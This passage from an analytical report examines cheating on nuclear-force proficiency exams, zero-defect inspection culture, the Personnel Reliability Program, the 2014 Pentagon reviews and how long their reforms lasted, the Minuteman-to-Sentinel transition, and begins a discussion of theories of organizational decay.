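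The Navy tightened control of the exams. Richardson also told Burns in August that he was strengthening ethics training and taking steps to ease the pressure on instructors. Better security should make cheating harder and riskier, and shorter workdays would leave more time to study, but neither would make the exam less important for promotion.

### One training ship and not the other

Charleston is good evidence that organized cheating can happen without neglect or low status. The Navy had given the program a powerful director, frequent inspections and clear rules about honesty, yet experienced instructors cheated for at least seven years. Neglect may still have done harm at Malmstrom. People at both places were overworked, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of overwork from that of the tests.

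Two cases also cannot show how often career-deciding tests lead to cheating. Investigators studied both places because people had cheated there. If 50 military units had tests this important, the same two scandals could have emerged whether only two units cheated or 25 did. To find out which, investigators would have to look for cheating in units that had no scandal.

Perry's team found cheating aboard only one of Charleston's two training ships, the former USS Daniel Webster. Richardson had been prepared to find that it had spread, but came to believe it had not. Instructors on the other ship belonged to the same unit and presumably had similar hours and the same reason to want the qualification. If they were honest, exam pressure alone was not enough to cause the cheating, and access to the stolen file probably made the difference. But the finding depends heavily on interviews, and people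 who had hidden the cheating for seven years had good reason to lie to investigators.

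## Zero-defect standards and inspections as causes of falsification

People at Malmstrom and Charleston worked long hours and took tests that decided their careers. The independent reviewers in 2014 thought the demand for perfection across the nuclear forces also made it harder for people to be honest.

A zero-defect standard is the expectation that people make no mistakes, even in minor matters. A high standard on critical steps instead requires leaders to decide where an error could do serious harm and to put their checks there. Under a zero-defect standard, cutting a sticker to the wrong size counts as a failure, and so does skipping a critical step such as reading the payload label before a missile leaves storage.

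The Air Force held its pilots to a high standard on selected material. Their monthly test covered "Bold Face", the actions they must remember under any stress. General Wilson of Global Strike Command said at the U.S. Air Force briefing on Malmstrom that missile crews had no such list and that he would create one.

The reviewers for the Department of Defense used "micro-perfection" to describe zero-defect demands that extended to non-essential tasks. They thought leaders made these demands mainly to avoid outside criticism. Headquarters at several levels sent down so many directives that no wing or submarine commander could comply with them all. After a failed inspection or an incident, someone often added another process meant to prevent a recurrence.

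### The argument step by step

The case against zero-defect standards runs as follows:

1. After 2007, the Air Force greatly increased inspections of its nuclear units.
2. A minor error by one person could make a whole wing fail.
3. Errors could end careers.
4. People therefore hid their errors or avoided looking for them.
5. Leaders lost sight of how well their units were performing.
6. The risk of a serious failure rose.

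The increase in inspections is well documented. There is reasonable evidence that people were afraid of making errors, but much less evidence that overall risk rose.

### Inspections after 2007

The Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011) counted the days that Minot, which has two wings, spent on special activities. Some days fall into more than one category.

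| Period | Major inspections or congressional visits | Major exercises or headquarters visits | No special activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 190 days | 98 days | 69 days |
| 2009 | 204 days | 192 days | 65 days |
| January–August 2010 | 168 days | 114 days | 25 days |

In 2009, Minot had fewer quiet days than there are weekend days in a year (about 104). In the first eight months of 2010, only about one day in ten was quiet.

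The inspection burden was still heavy in 2013. Minot's missile wing alone had 32 inspections or similar events that year, which took up more than 100 days, according to the Department of Defense. It also received 59 visits, including one from a French delegation. The problem extended to the Navy, whose missile maintenance unit at Bangor recorded 100 outside inspections in a year.

The Defense Science Board concluded that the extra oversight had worked, and that the risk of another unauthorized transfer of a nuclear weapon was now near zero. But inspections had become so frequent that units had no time to correct the faults inspectors found, because the same people had to prepare for each inspection, go through it and make the corrections. The board wanted to return to one surety inspection and one readiness inspection every 18 months, with earlier reinspection only after an unsatisfactory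 grade or a significant negative trend.

Kristensen pointed out that the board did not show in detail how much the units' proficiency had changed, and wished it had covered their inspection grades. The board's judgment that the extra inspections had worked therefore rests mostly on visits and interviews.

### How inspection became the mission

By 2014, some units told Department of Defense reviewers that their daily focus was on what inspectors would check. The reviewers described this attitude as "inspection is the mission". A senior sergeant told them that his people spent more time proving they were doing the job right than doing it.

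The change came partly from headquarters' efforts to protect itself. Six months before each surety inspection, a team made a "staff assistance visit", which was supposed to help with problems the unit's commander had raised. The Defense Science Board found that headquarters or the team usually chose the subjects. In Global Strike Command and in Europe, the team reported its findings upward and the commander had to answer them, so the visit had become another inspection, though an ungraded one. Several commanders thought headquarters used these visits to protect itself from the embarrassment of a unit failing.

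Some checks took a lot of time and had little bearing on surety. Units demonstrated their skills on worn training weapons, and inspectors made technicians find, assess and record every old scratch, which could add an hour to a 30-minute task. A supply group at Hill had to keep two years of paper printouts, about 400,000 pages a quarter, although the same data was available electronically. Inspectors checked that no quarter was missing.

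Inspection also took experienced people away from maintenance. By August 2010, nearly 48 percent of the senior sergeants in nuclear weapons maintenance were at higher headquarters, writing policy or inspecting units. Mistakes, which are more common among inexperienced crews, led to more inspections.

### From one error to a failed wing

According to the Department of Defense, one person's mistake and one inspector's judgment could fail an entire wing or submarine, even when the error was not clearly critical. Inspectors sometimes failed a procedure because of what they thought its author had intended. The Defense Science Board described a unit that failed an inspection because inspectors had not seen a technician perform a step and would not take the technicians' word for it.

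The risk was greater for a wing because of its size. The Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review*, the public version of a classified study from 2014, notes that a submarine inspection involves 180 sailors and a missile wing inspection about 4,000 airmen. Suppose that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a visible error during an inspection, an invented figure, and that any error fails the unit. If errors are independent, the chances of failure are

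submarine: 1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰ ≈ 16 percent

wing: 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent.

Most units passed their inspections, so inspectors did not fail a wing for every error. But commanders could not know in advance which errors would matter, so they had a reason to supervise all the work. Wilson said at the U.S. Air Force briefing that lieutenants and captains at the missile sites were calling their squadron or group commanders for permission when they should have made the decisions themselves.

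Most of the evidence that errors ended careers concerns what people believed. Wilson said that nuclear airmen thought any error would attract high-level attention and could end their careers. The best-known dismissals followed large failures, such as the Minot flight. An officer did lose his post over the failed inspection at Malmstrom in 2013, but that was a failure by the wing rather than a slip by one person. Still, people who believe a small mistake will ruin them have a motive to hide it, whether or not they are right.

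### What people hid

Wilson said the fear of failure "kept Airmen from identifying their weaknesses and working to correct them". The internal Department of Defense review likewise found problems that were common knowledge in the field but that nobody had reported to leaders. It also described old problems that people reported less and less because nothing was done about them. That decline seems to have come more from a sense that reporting was useless than from fear, and fewer inspections would not reverse it.

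Commanders could also keep bad news from headquarters by not lowering a unit's readiness rating. Department of Defense reviewers described a unit that had nearly 100 percent of its authorized staff, but only 40 percent of its authorized journeymen and supervisors and 140 percent of its authorized apprentices. Headquarters would probably assume that such a unit was fully capable unless its commander lowered the rating, which commanders were reluctant to do. The staffing measure was partly at fault, since it would have misled leaders even if everyone had been candid.

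The clearest falsification was cheating on written tests, which investigators at Malmstrom linked to the pressure for perfect scores. Nobody has shown that airmen falsified weapons records on a similar scale. Admiral Donald's findings at the missile bases showed that the reluctance to record faults predated the extra inspections.

### Dishonest reporting in the Army

*Lying to Ourselves* (2015), a study of the Army by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, helps explain how honest people come to submit false reports. It describes what officers told them about routine reporting and cites an earlier Army study in which company commanders had 256 days a year available for training and 297 days' worth of mandatory requirements. Even a commander who did nothing else could complete only 86 percent of the requirements (256/297), so commanders who reported full compliance could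 not all have been telling the truth.

Officers often began by insisting to Wong and Gerras that they did not lie. When asked how they met particular requirements, many described reporting training or checks that their units had not done properly. One officer told of a squad whose best student took an online course for every member so that each had a certificate. Superiors had once been in the same position, so they had reason to know that such reports were unreliable. Wong and Gerras thought that officers had grown numb to reporting falsely because they did it so often and used milder words for it.

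This is good evidence that an impossible workload can produce false reports without a ring of cheats or an unusually harsh inspector. The finding fits the nuclear forces well, because wing commanders there also had more directives than they could follow. But the study relies on what officers said in discussions and does not measure how often they lied. It also mostly concerns paperwork and mandatory training, which officers may treat less seriously than work on a warhead. Its main recommendation was that the Army impose fewer requirements, which is different from punishing errors less.

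### The Personnel Reliability Program

The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which screens people who work with nuclear weapons, shows how inspections can distort a safeguard. The program was supposed to help commanders judge whether their people were fit for duty, but by 2014 much of the effort went into making the records perfect.

The written standard was strict but attainable. It required "no reasonable doubt" about a person's reliability, whereas an older version had required no doubt at all. When the Defense Science Board asked commanders in 2010 what the standard was, none of them quoted the written one, and in practice they were still trying to remove all doubt.

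Units suspended people for the mere possibility of a problem. Someone who was referred to an off-base dentist for a filling was automatically suspended and had to report to the base's medical staff before returning to work. The Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* (2013) found that this could take three to five days. Department of Defense rules did not require the suspension, and local units had added many of the extra steps.

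Colleagues had to cover the work of suspended staff. The Defense Science Board reported in 2011 that a typical unit had 90 percent or less of its staff even before suspensions, which could remove another 10 percent. With about 80 percent of its staff available, a unit could complete its full workload only if each person did a quarter more work (1/0.8 = 1.25). The board thought it strange to risk exhausting guards and technicians to avoid the risk from a routine dental filling.

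By 2014 the Pentagon had removed most of the unnecessary requirements, but Department of Defense reviewers found no commander who had ordered an end to the old practices. Most commanders admitted that they kept the practices to defend themselves against inspectors, not because they learned anything useful about their people.

This caution was partly rational. The newer rules required inspectors to accept records that were 95 percent correct and to look back no more than five years. But the Defense Science Board heard that some still examined files from before a person's latest certification. At one base, inspectors recorded a major finding because identification stickers measured 1.5 inches instead of 2. A commander who dropped the old checks would have saved other people's time but personally risked a bad grade. To persuade commanders to stop, the Air Force would have had to change inspectors'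 behavior as well as the rules.

The program also gave people reasons to hide or fake health problems. Some put off seeing a doctor. According to the Department of Defense, some airmen claimed to be stressed to escape unpleasant duty, which people in the force called "playing the card". Commanders' files could therefore be in perfect order and still omit real illnesses and include false complaints.

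The files also concentrated on the effects of medicine, but when the board asked commanders and the program's administrators in 2010, they were far more worried about stress from work, family and money. Supervisors who see a technician every day can notice that stress more easily than inspectors reading medical records. The board had watched attempts to reform the program for more than 15 years and found that each improvement was short-lived.

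### Did the risk rise?

The reviewers for the Department of Defense wrote that "micro-perfection generates macro-risk". The best evidence for this is cases in which removing a small risk created a larger one.

In Europe, crews used a hoist inside a maintenance truck to move nuclear bombs. The bolts holding the hoist ended flush with their nuts, although the specification required two threads to show. The hoist had worked this way for 22 years without trouble, but the Air Force's European command banned it, according to the Defense Science Board. Crews then had to move bombs into the truck with a forklift and lift the 200-pound tail sections by hand, which the board thought was far more dangerous than the short bolts. The Air Force had resolved the problem by the time the board finished its report.

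Missile technicians faced a similar problem with scratches on warhead components. If their manual did not cover a mark, they had to stop work, return the component to storage and ask an engineer. The Defense Science Board reported that this happened 55 times at one squadron between May and August 2010, and that engineers found the component serviceable in 52 of those cases. Each stoppage took about a day of a crew's time and required extra handling of nuclear components. The other three cases show that the rule had some value, but a better manual would have let technicians pass the harmless marks and refer only the doubtful ones.

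These examples show that some precautions increased some risks, but they do not show that the nuclear forces became more dangerous overall after 2007. The board's finding about unauthorized transfers suggests that one serious danger had become much smaller.

### The favorable review of 2013

In its 2013 report, the Defense Science Board called the nuclear forces "thoroughly professional, disciplined, committed to the mission". The board had collected its information between August and December 2012, when officers at Malmstrom were probably already sharing test answers. The Air Force did not disclose the cheating until January 2014.

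Welch led this review and co-led the independent one of 2014. After hearing his conclusions in 2013, the Air Force's chief of staff, General Mark Welsh, told other generals by email that the findings gave him no reason to suspect a "larger, hidden problem". Burns (2014), in *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013*, notes that it is unclear whether the Air Force read the report too favorably or the board missed signs of trouble. Air & Space Forces Magazine also quoted the general responsible for nuclear matters at Air Force headquarters as calling the morale of Minuteman crews "exceedingly good".

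The report found morale better than in 2010, but warned of a high risk of failure if airmen had to keep compensating for staff shortages and bad equipment. It also harshly criticized the PRP. A spokeswoman for Welsh said he had understood the report to be mainly about organization, not people's attitudes.

The board's reliance on interviews probably explains much of what it missed. Its members visited units and talked to people, who complained freely about broken test equipment and pointless forms. Those complaints incriminated nobody, but an officer who mentioned cheating would have exposed himself and his friends. Interviews are therefore better at uncovering problems people resent than misconduct they take part in. The board might have learned more by giving a surprise test and comparing the number of perfect scores with the number on the usual monthly tests.

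Fourteen months later, Welch and his co-leader reported that leaders had allowed a "climate of fear" to develop. The forces are unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. After the cheating scandal, Defense Secretary Hagel had specifically asked the reviewers to examine personnel and testing, and people at the bases already knew these subjects were under review.

### Thin inspections, honest officers and older cheating

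One objection is that weak inspections had helped cause the trouble. Welch told senators in February 2008 that the scope of inspections had become "too thin" to demonstrate readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Three years later, his board wanted fewer inspections. These positions are compatible because more inspections do not necessarily test the right things. Before 2007, inspectors watched crews open storage structures but did not report the shortcuts that contributed to the Minot flight, and after the flight inspectors' checks included measuring stickers.

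Many officers under the same pressure did not cheat. Even at Malmstrom, Holmes upheld no allegations against most of the launch officers. When Wilson blamed a culture of perfection, a reporter at the U.S. Air Force briefing said it sounded "almost like an excuse". That objection works against any claim that the pressure left officers no choice, but pressure can make cheating more common without forcing anyone to cheat. The Department of Defense reviewers blamed the testing culture and also said that the people who cheated had made the wrong choice.

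A more serious difficulty is that the cheating began before the inspections added after the Minot flight. Someone stole the Charleston exam file before 2007, and former launch officers described cheating as far back as the 1970s. The inspections could at most have made the cheating worse, and there are no earlier figures to show whether they did. The demand for perfection may be much older than the inspections, since one officer from the 1970s remembered "Management By Fear". It could therefore have caused the older cheating too, but Kristensen doubted that there had ever been a time without defects to return to.

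### Redundancy and the steps that must be right

Some steps in nuclear work need near-perfect results. In 2011, the Defense Science Board wanted fewer inspections but still wanted exact instructions, to rule out shortcuts such as preparing the load at Minot before the check in storage was complete.

Wilson's answer was that a system can produce reliable results without error-free individuals. He told reporters that trying to eliminate all human error was unrealistic, because the missile mission was built around redundancy in the weapon's design, standard procedures and teamwork. Suppose that an officer makes an error on 1 step in 100 and that a partner catches nine errors out of ten. The pair's rate of uncorrected errors is

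1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

Now suppose that fear of punishment makes the officer twice as careful, but also makes the partner reluctant to point out mistakes, so that only half are corrected. The rate becomes

1/200 × 1/2 = 1/400.

The crew has become two and a half times worse even though the individual has improved. These numbers are invented, and fear could also make partners check more carefully. But the example shows why a commander should care as much about whether people speak up as about how often they make mistakes.

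Redundancy fails if people stop making their own checks, as they did at Minot. Wilson's approach therefore still needs a strict rule that each person performs the critical checks. Leaders have to decide which checks are critical, which is difficult because in 2006 a bomber crew might well have called the flashlight inspection of a supposedly inert missile a pointless chore. A useful test is to ask what would happen if everyone's assumptions about the object were wrong. In that case, skipping a payload check could send live warheads across the country, while a sticker half an inch too small would still do no harm.

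Leaders can also be strict about a step without harshly punishing everyone who gets it wrong. The Department of Defense reviewers recommended that the usual response to an error be more information, training or supervision rather than punishment. A technician who reports misreading a payload label could then repeat the check and get help, while one who deliberately skips the check and signs the form would still face discipline.

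## The 2014 reviews and how long their reforms lasted

In 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces after the cheating at Malmstrom and the misconduct of two senior officers. He received many recommendations that year, including advice to retrain people after an error rather than punish them. The Pentagon had already reformed these forces after the Minot flight and the Taiwan shipment, so the reviewers also tried to explain why those reforms had not been enough.

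Welch and Harvey, the retired general and admiral, led the independent review. Madelyn Creedon, an assistant secretary of defense, and Rear Admiral Peter Fanta led the internal one with a command sergeant major from US Strategic Command. The teams visited every operational nuclear base in the United States and interviewed more than 1,000 people, from enlisted personnel to contractors, according to the Department of Defense. The independent report is public, but the internal one remains classified because it covers readiness and other operational matters, and only a short summary of it is available.

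The Pentagon describes the two teams' conclusions as consistent. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the teams visited the same bases within a few months of each other and probably heard from many of the same people. Lowther counts four sets of visiting teams at the missile wings in four months, which was a burden on units that already complained of too many inspections.

### Lost margin and the say-do gap

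The independent reviewers used "margin" to mean the spare people, time and equipment that let a unit absorb a problem without harm to its mission. They thought the nuclear forces had used up the margin they once had. People gave up family time and professional training to make up for the shortage.

The test equipment for missile maintenance was so unreliable that technicians took extra sets to remote silos in the hope that one would work, although the sets were already scarce. Department of Defense reviewers wrote that waiting for parts added to workdays that routinely lasted 14 to 16 hours.

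New technicians also took a long time to become useful. Some on a four-year posting waited 12 to 20 months to start training, which then took another 3 to 12 months. Of their 48 months at the base, they spent between

48 − 20 − 12 = 16 months

and

48 − 12 − 3 = 33 months

as qualified technicians. A personnel policy let airmen transfer after three years, and for those who did, the range fell to between 4 and 21 months. The Navy had a similar problem. Its reactor operators sometimes waited a year between classroom and reactor training, which used up a sixth of a six-year enlistment.

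The reviewers described a "say-do gap" between the priorities leaders declared and the support they gave. Leaders called the nuclear mission uniquely important, but launch crews worked with equipment that had been broken for months or years and repair orders that were more than five years old. Troops noted that replacing a failing piece of test equipment could take longer than fielding a major weapon system.

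The loss of margin and the say-do gap made each other worse. Crews met their targets despite shortages, so leaders saw no need to send more parts, and the next shortage fell on people who were already tired.

The reviewers also offered a less convincing piece of evidence for the say-do gap, which was that current leaders did not respond when former officials questioned the need for nuclear weapons. They recommended that the Pentagon monitor such statements and answer them publicly. Public answers might have pleased the troops, but they would not have fixed material problems such as broken test equipment. The recommendation also resembles the advocacy that Kristensen had criticized in the 2008 task force's work.

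### Why the earlier reforms faded

The independent reviewers thought the reforms after 2007 had been necessary and had fixed several broken processes. But in many areas "the level of attention soon waned". People in the force said leaders would react severely to an incident that made the news, then go back to business as usual a few months later.

The reviewers attributed this to the lack of a leader who was clearly responsible for the nuclear mission and senior enough to change the culture and see reforms through. A three-star general led Global Strike Command, while four-star generals led the commands for air combat, airlift and space. The chief of staff was therefore the Air Force's only four-star officer with direct responsibility for the nuclear forces, and he could not attend to them daily. Supporting these forces involved ten major activities, spread across at least 12 headquarters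 and field organizations.

Unclear ownership probably explains much of the poor follow-through in the Air Force. It explains less about the nuclear forces as a whole, because the reviewers found a "surprisingly similar set of attitudes and issues" across them. Ownership was much clearer in the Navy, yet its sailors also described overwork and excessive inspections. Money may have mattered as much as ownership. Lowther writes that Global Strike Command had too little funding and too few people from the start, and a four-star commander would not by itself have supplied either.

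The internal reviewers found some problems that leaders had ignored and others that nobody had reported to them. They also found problems that leaders had tried to fix, but the fixes had made them worse or created new ones.

The public summary gives no examples, but some cases in the independent report seem to fit. Faults that shut down launch control centers had recurred for a decade, apparently without a lasting repair. At the Navy's reactor school, a remedy did harm. The school's aging training reactors could not handle enough students, so the Navy let each instructor take twice as many. None of the instructors who met the reviewers thought this was a good idea. Training suffered, and the change added to the workload of instructors, some of whom cheated on their own exam.

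Some problems may not have reached leaders. For example, a medical officer who served four nuclear units insisted on reviewing each newcomer's entire record, although the rules did not require it. The review could keep a new arrival from useful work for six to eight weeks, and nobody in the chain of command had objected.

Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A launch center with a known fault needs money and a deadline. Before doubling class sizes, someone should have asked the instructors what would happen, and then checked. Problems that nobody reports will continue until people believe reporting them is safe and worth the trouble.

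### What the Pentagon changed

The missile force started its reforms before either review was complete. After the cheating became public, General Wilson of Global Strike Command set up the Force Improvement Program, in which junior airmen and officers asked their peers what was wrong and drafted remedies. They interviewed 835 people, surveyed another 1,800 and made more than 300 recommendations in March 2014.

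Hagel announced wider reforms in November in the Department of Defense's *Statement on the Nuclear Enterprise Review & Reforms*. The table combines them with the changes Lowther found at the missile bases early in 2015.

| Area | Change |
|---|---|
| Funding | The Air Force moved over $160 million in fiscal 2014 and $150 million in fiscal 2015 to urgent needs, and Hagel promised billions more over five years |
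| Staffing | Global Strike Command received about 1,100 extra posts, over 700 of them for the missile force, and the Air Force exempted 4,000 airmen from cuts |
| Pay and recognition | The Air Force introduced incentive pay for critical nuclear jobs and a medal for nuclear service |
| Rank | The head of Global Strike Command became a four-star general, and the head of the Air Force's nuclear staff a three-star |
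| Testing | The Air Force made the monthly tests pass-fail and then replaced them with simulator sessions |
| Careers | Launch officers would spend three years on alert and then three as instructors or evaluators |
| Equipment | Crews received 95 four-wheel-drive trucks, and maintenance teams could replace tools that were up to 40 years old |
| Oversight | A group of senior officials would report to the secretary about every 90 days |

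Under the new career pattern, capable officers could no longer escape most alert duty by becoming instructors early.

Hagel said that earlier reviews had lacked follow-up, so he created the Nuclear Deterrent Enterprise Review Group and told the Pentagon's cost assessment office to track every reform and its effects. But the Pentagon rejected a recommendation to put one senior official in charge of the whole nuclear enterprise, because Hagel thought the group was sufficient. A committee can alert several departments to a problem, but its members all have other jobs. The decision was risky because the reviewers had blamed the failure of the earlier reforms on a lack of ownership.

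### What would count as lasting

A reform is durable if it keeps working after the scandal has faded, the extra money has run out and the people behind it have left. The easiest evidence to collect is that someone completed the planned action, such as buying trucks or creating a post. Better evidence is a change in behavior, such as technicians no longer taking spare test sets to a silo now that the first one works.

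Reforms face their hardest test when new leaders arrive who have other priorities and did not live through the scandal. Someone still has to replace the trucks when they wear out, perhaps during a war. In early 2015, experienced launch officers told Lowther they worried that a new commander or Air Force secretary might move the money and people elsewhere, as had happened after the Cold War.

By then, Lowther reported, the Air Force had carried out or begun 98 percent of the Force Improvement Program's recommendations. That was fast, but the figure doesn't separate finished changes from those just started. It is also weak evidence that the changes would last, because the program was less than a year old and most of the leaders who had started it were still in charge.

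### Counting closed recommendations

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) tracked the reforms for Congress. According to its July 2016 report, *Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise Reviews*, the Pentagon had drawn 175 recommendations from the two reviews and a memorandum by the head of US Strategic Command. Many concerned more than one organization, so the Pentagon divided them into 247 items. It had also set 430 measures and 434 milestones.

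Later counts come from GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* reports (2020 and 2021). The November 2018 figures are derived from the number of items closed between then and 2020.

| Date | Items closed | Items open |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | 20 | 227 |
| November 2018 | 151 | 96 |
| March 2020 | 156 | 91 |
| May 2021 | 165 | 82 |

The Pentagon closed about four items a month until November 2018 and then about one every two months. Officials partly blamed the pandemic, which had reduced the number of oversight meetings. At the pace of the last 14 months in the table, closing the remaining 82 items would take

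82 × 14/9 ≈ 128 months,

or until early 2032. This sounds like failure, but in 2016 officials had told GAO to expect about 15 years for most of the work. Many of the remaining items depended on new weapons and long repair programs. The pace is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon had lost interest.

The quality of the closures is a bigger concern. To close an item, officials were supposed to confirm that all the actions were complete and that the underlying problem was gone. If they had applied this rule well, the number of closed items would have been a reasonable measure of success.

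But in 2021 GAO found that a key measure for many items was unreliable. The Pentagon was using surveys of the mood in each unit to judge whether its reforms had improved morale, but the data had errors and gaps, and response rates were low. The officials who tracked the reforms had never reviewed whether the surveys suited this purpose. GAO concluded that the Pentagon could not effectively tell whether its actions had solved the original problems.

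A recommendation can be closed while the problem it addresses remains. A 2015 review made 13 related recommendations about the systems that carry nuclear orders. By May 2021 the Pentagon had closed eight, and officials wanted to close another four because regular processes now existed for working on the problems, not because they had solved them all.

An earlier GAO report, *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), criticized the Pentagon for not consistently recording the risks that came with its reforms. These risks included unintended effects, which the internal reviewers had already seen with earlier remedies. In January 2018, the Pentagon told its staff to start recording these risks.

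The oversight group did not last either. It survived the change of administration in 2017, but the Pentagon disbanded it in January 2021. The acting defense secretary set up a replacement on 14 January, six days before the next administration took office. By August, new leaders had reviewed the replacement group's charter, but the group had not met. The Pentagon had also dropped a plan for a dashboard to monitor long-term problems, because filling it with data would cost too much.

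By 2022 the Pentagon had also replaced this second group with nuclear meetings of an existing committee that the deputy secretary runs. Officials had defended ending the first group by saying that quarterly briefings to the secretary held leaders' attention better. They may have been right, and leaders can stay attentive through a change of committee. But each change made it unclear for a time who was responsible for what, the problem Hagel's group was meant to fix.

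In October 2022 the Pentagon responded to the criticism by telling every organization with open items to check each year whether its measures were still suitable. GAO's online update to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) lists all four of the report's recommendations as implemented. GAO accepted the new instructions as sufficient, although issuing them does not show that anyone has carried out a useful annual check.

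### Guards, staffing and morale in 2021

For its 2021 report, GAO also interviewed some of the people who guard nuclear weapons. Their views help in judging the reforms because guards had been among the unhappiest people in the missile force. The units chose who took part, so the interviews may have missed some of the angriest guards.

Several improvements had lasted six or seven years. The Air Force had funded more than 860 additional guard posts since 2014. Guards said special duty pay had helped morale in the missile fields. The Air Force had moved its guards from the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) to a simpler standard for carrying weapons. The guards liked this change, though some still complained about the paperwork.

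Other problems from 2014 persisted. The Air Force had 4,636 funded guard positions at its nuclear bases and another 527 unfilled ones, about one in ten of the total (527/5,163). Guards often worked long hours and had little slack if someone was away, the problem the 2014 reviewers had called lost margin. Some bought extra cold-weather clothing with their own money. Staff at one base said the readiness system still did not record people's qualifications well.

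GAO also heard that funding, especially for vehicles and equipment, did not always match the claim that nuclear work was a top priority. Reviewers had named this problem the say-do gap seven years earlier. A review led by Global Strike Command in 2017 and 2018 had also found problems in the guard force that matched those of 2014.

| Reform | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Four-star head of Global Strike Command | Still in place in 2025 |
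| Treating silos and control centers as part of the missile system | Still official practice in 2025 |
| Extra pay for guards in the missile fields | In place in 2021, and guards valued it |
| Extra guard posts | Funded, but about one position in ten was empty in 2021 |
| Better reporting of staff qualifications | Still weak at one base in 2021 |
| Senior oversight group | Disbanded in 2021, and its successor replaced by 2022 |

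Changes to ranks and official definitions seem to have lasted best. They cost little to keep, and someone would have to decide to reverse them. Staffing and equipment need new money every year, so they can decline without anyone deciding that they should.

### Accidents, misconduct and relapse

The first accident after the cheating scandal came too early to test the reforms. On 16 May 2014 a missile at F. E. Warren stopped working during a diagnostic test. While a maintenance team was troubleshooting it, the team's chief took a step that the technical guidance did not call for, causing about $1.8 million in damage. Investigators for Air Force Global Strike Command found that he had been properly trained for the task and had made a mistake.

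The command suspended the three team members' certification, retrained them and returned them to duty. It also improved the guidance and the training, and told the other wings about the conditions that had led to the accident. The independent reviewers recommended similar steps a few weeks later. The details are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chief's mistake was isolated or whether teams often went beyond the manual when troubleshooting.

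Later incidents involved misconduct and lost equipment:

- In 2018 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen over a drug ring at F. E. Warren. Some of them guarded the missile field and had used LSD, though prosecutors did not accuse them of using it on duty.
- In May 2018 Minot's missile wing lost a box of grenade ammunition that fell from a vehicle, and an inventory then showed that a machine gun was missing. The Air Force removed the commander of the wing's guards.
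- Early in 2023 the Air Force removed two commanders and four of their subordinates at Minot. It cited a loss of confidence, and press reports linked the decision to a failed nuclear inspection.

A force of many thousands, most of them young, will have some drug cases and lose some equipment even if its reforms succeed. Suppose that the missile and bomber forces once had an average of two newsworthy incidents a year, and that reform halved this to one. These numbers are invented. If incidents occur independently, the chance of two or more in a given year after the reform is

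1 − e⁻¹ − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.26.

So in about one year in four, the reformed force would still look at least as bad as the old average.

Evidence of relapse has to be more specific, such as a rising rate of incidents over several years or the return of a practice that the reforms were meant to end. The drug ring partly fits the second description, because a group of screened airmen hid misconduct from their superiors, as at Malmstrom. But the 2014 reforms were aimed mainly at tests, staffing and equipment, and there is no comparison of this drug use with drug use among similar young airmen elsewhere.

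The ammunition and the machine gun were conventional, and a routine inventory revealed that the gun was missing. After the Taiwan shipment, by contrast, the Air Force's records were too poor for it to detect four missing fuzes. The removals of 2023 are hard to interpret because a failed inspection may mean that a unit had declined or that inspectors had become better at finding faults. The Pentagon stopped releasing inspection grades in 2017, so outsiders cannot check which explanation fits the trend.

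The less publicized findings on guards are more informative than any of these incidents. Several groups found the same shortages of people and equipment years after the Pentagon promised to fix them, which is unlikely to be bad luck. But the findings are better evidence that the fixes were incomplete than that the problems returned, because it's not clear that the shortages ever went away.

### Old missiles and a late replacement

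In 2015 Lowther wrote that the replacement of the Minuteman III would be a telling sign of the Air Force's commitment to its missile force. The Air Force first deployed the missile in 1970 and expected it to last ten years. It planned to retire the last Minuteman IIIs in 2036, after replacing them with a new missile called Sentinel.

Sentinel is now years late, and GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) estimates its cost at more than $140 billion. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that costs had grown by 37 percent, enough to trigger a review that could have ended the program. The Pentagon kept the program but ordered a restructuring. It blamed the cost growth on an unrealistic schedule, an incomplete design and the decline of the industry that builds such missiles.

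The Air Force may now keep the Minuteman in service until 2050, when the system would be 80 years old. The Arms Control Association's *GAO*, an article on the study, reports that officials were confident this was possible but admitted they did not know how some of the ground electronics would age. Crews would have to maintain this equipment while the Air Force built and tested its replacement, so the transition will need the kind of spare capacity the 2014 reviewers could not find.

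Neglect alone does not explain the delay, since the government is spending $140 billion on the mission. But the Pentagon also found that the Air Force's organization was inadequate for a program this large, which resembles earlier complaints about divided responsibility. In August 2024 the Air Force put the Minuteman and Sentinel offices under one leader.

GAO's main criticism in 2025 was that the Air Force had no plan for managing the risks of the transition. Military Times (2026) reported in February that the Air Force still lacked one, that Sentinel's software was behind schedule, and that parts for the Minuteman's annual test flights might run short. Without a plan, nobody has set out in one place what the missile wings will need if the old system has to last another 25 years. The lack of a plan does not prove that the Air Force is ignoring the risks, since GAO holds most large projects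 to the same planning standards.

In 2014 the independent reviewers met missile crews who doubted that their force had a future, because a decade of studies had not produced an approved replacement missile. A replacement now has approval and a very large budget, but many of today's launch officers will probably leave the missile force before it arrives.

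## Theories of how safe organizations decay, tested on these cases

The official reviewers studied one military system after it had failed, and they explained the failures of 2006 to 2014 mainly by neglect, divided authority and demands for perfection. Sociologists and engineers had already built more general theories from other accidents, including the loss of a space shuttle and the capsizing of a ferry. Each theory implies that an investigator should find something different, so the four nuclear cases can count against some of them.

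### Normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The O-rings had caused problems on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added a heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning.

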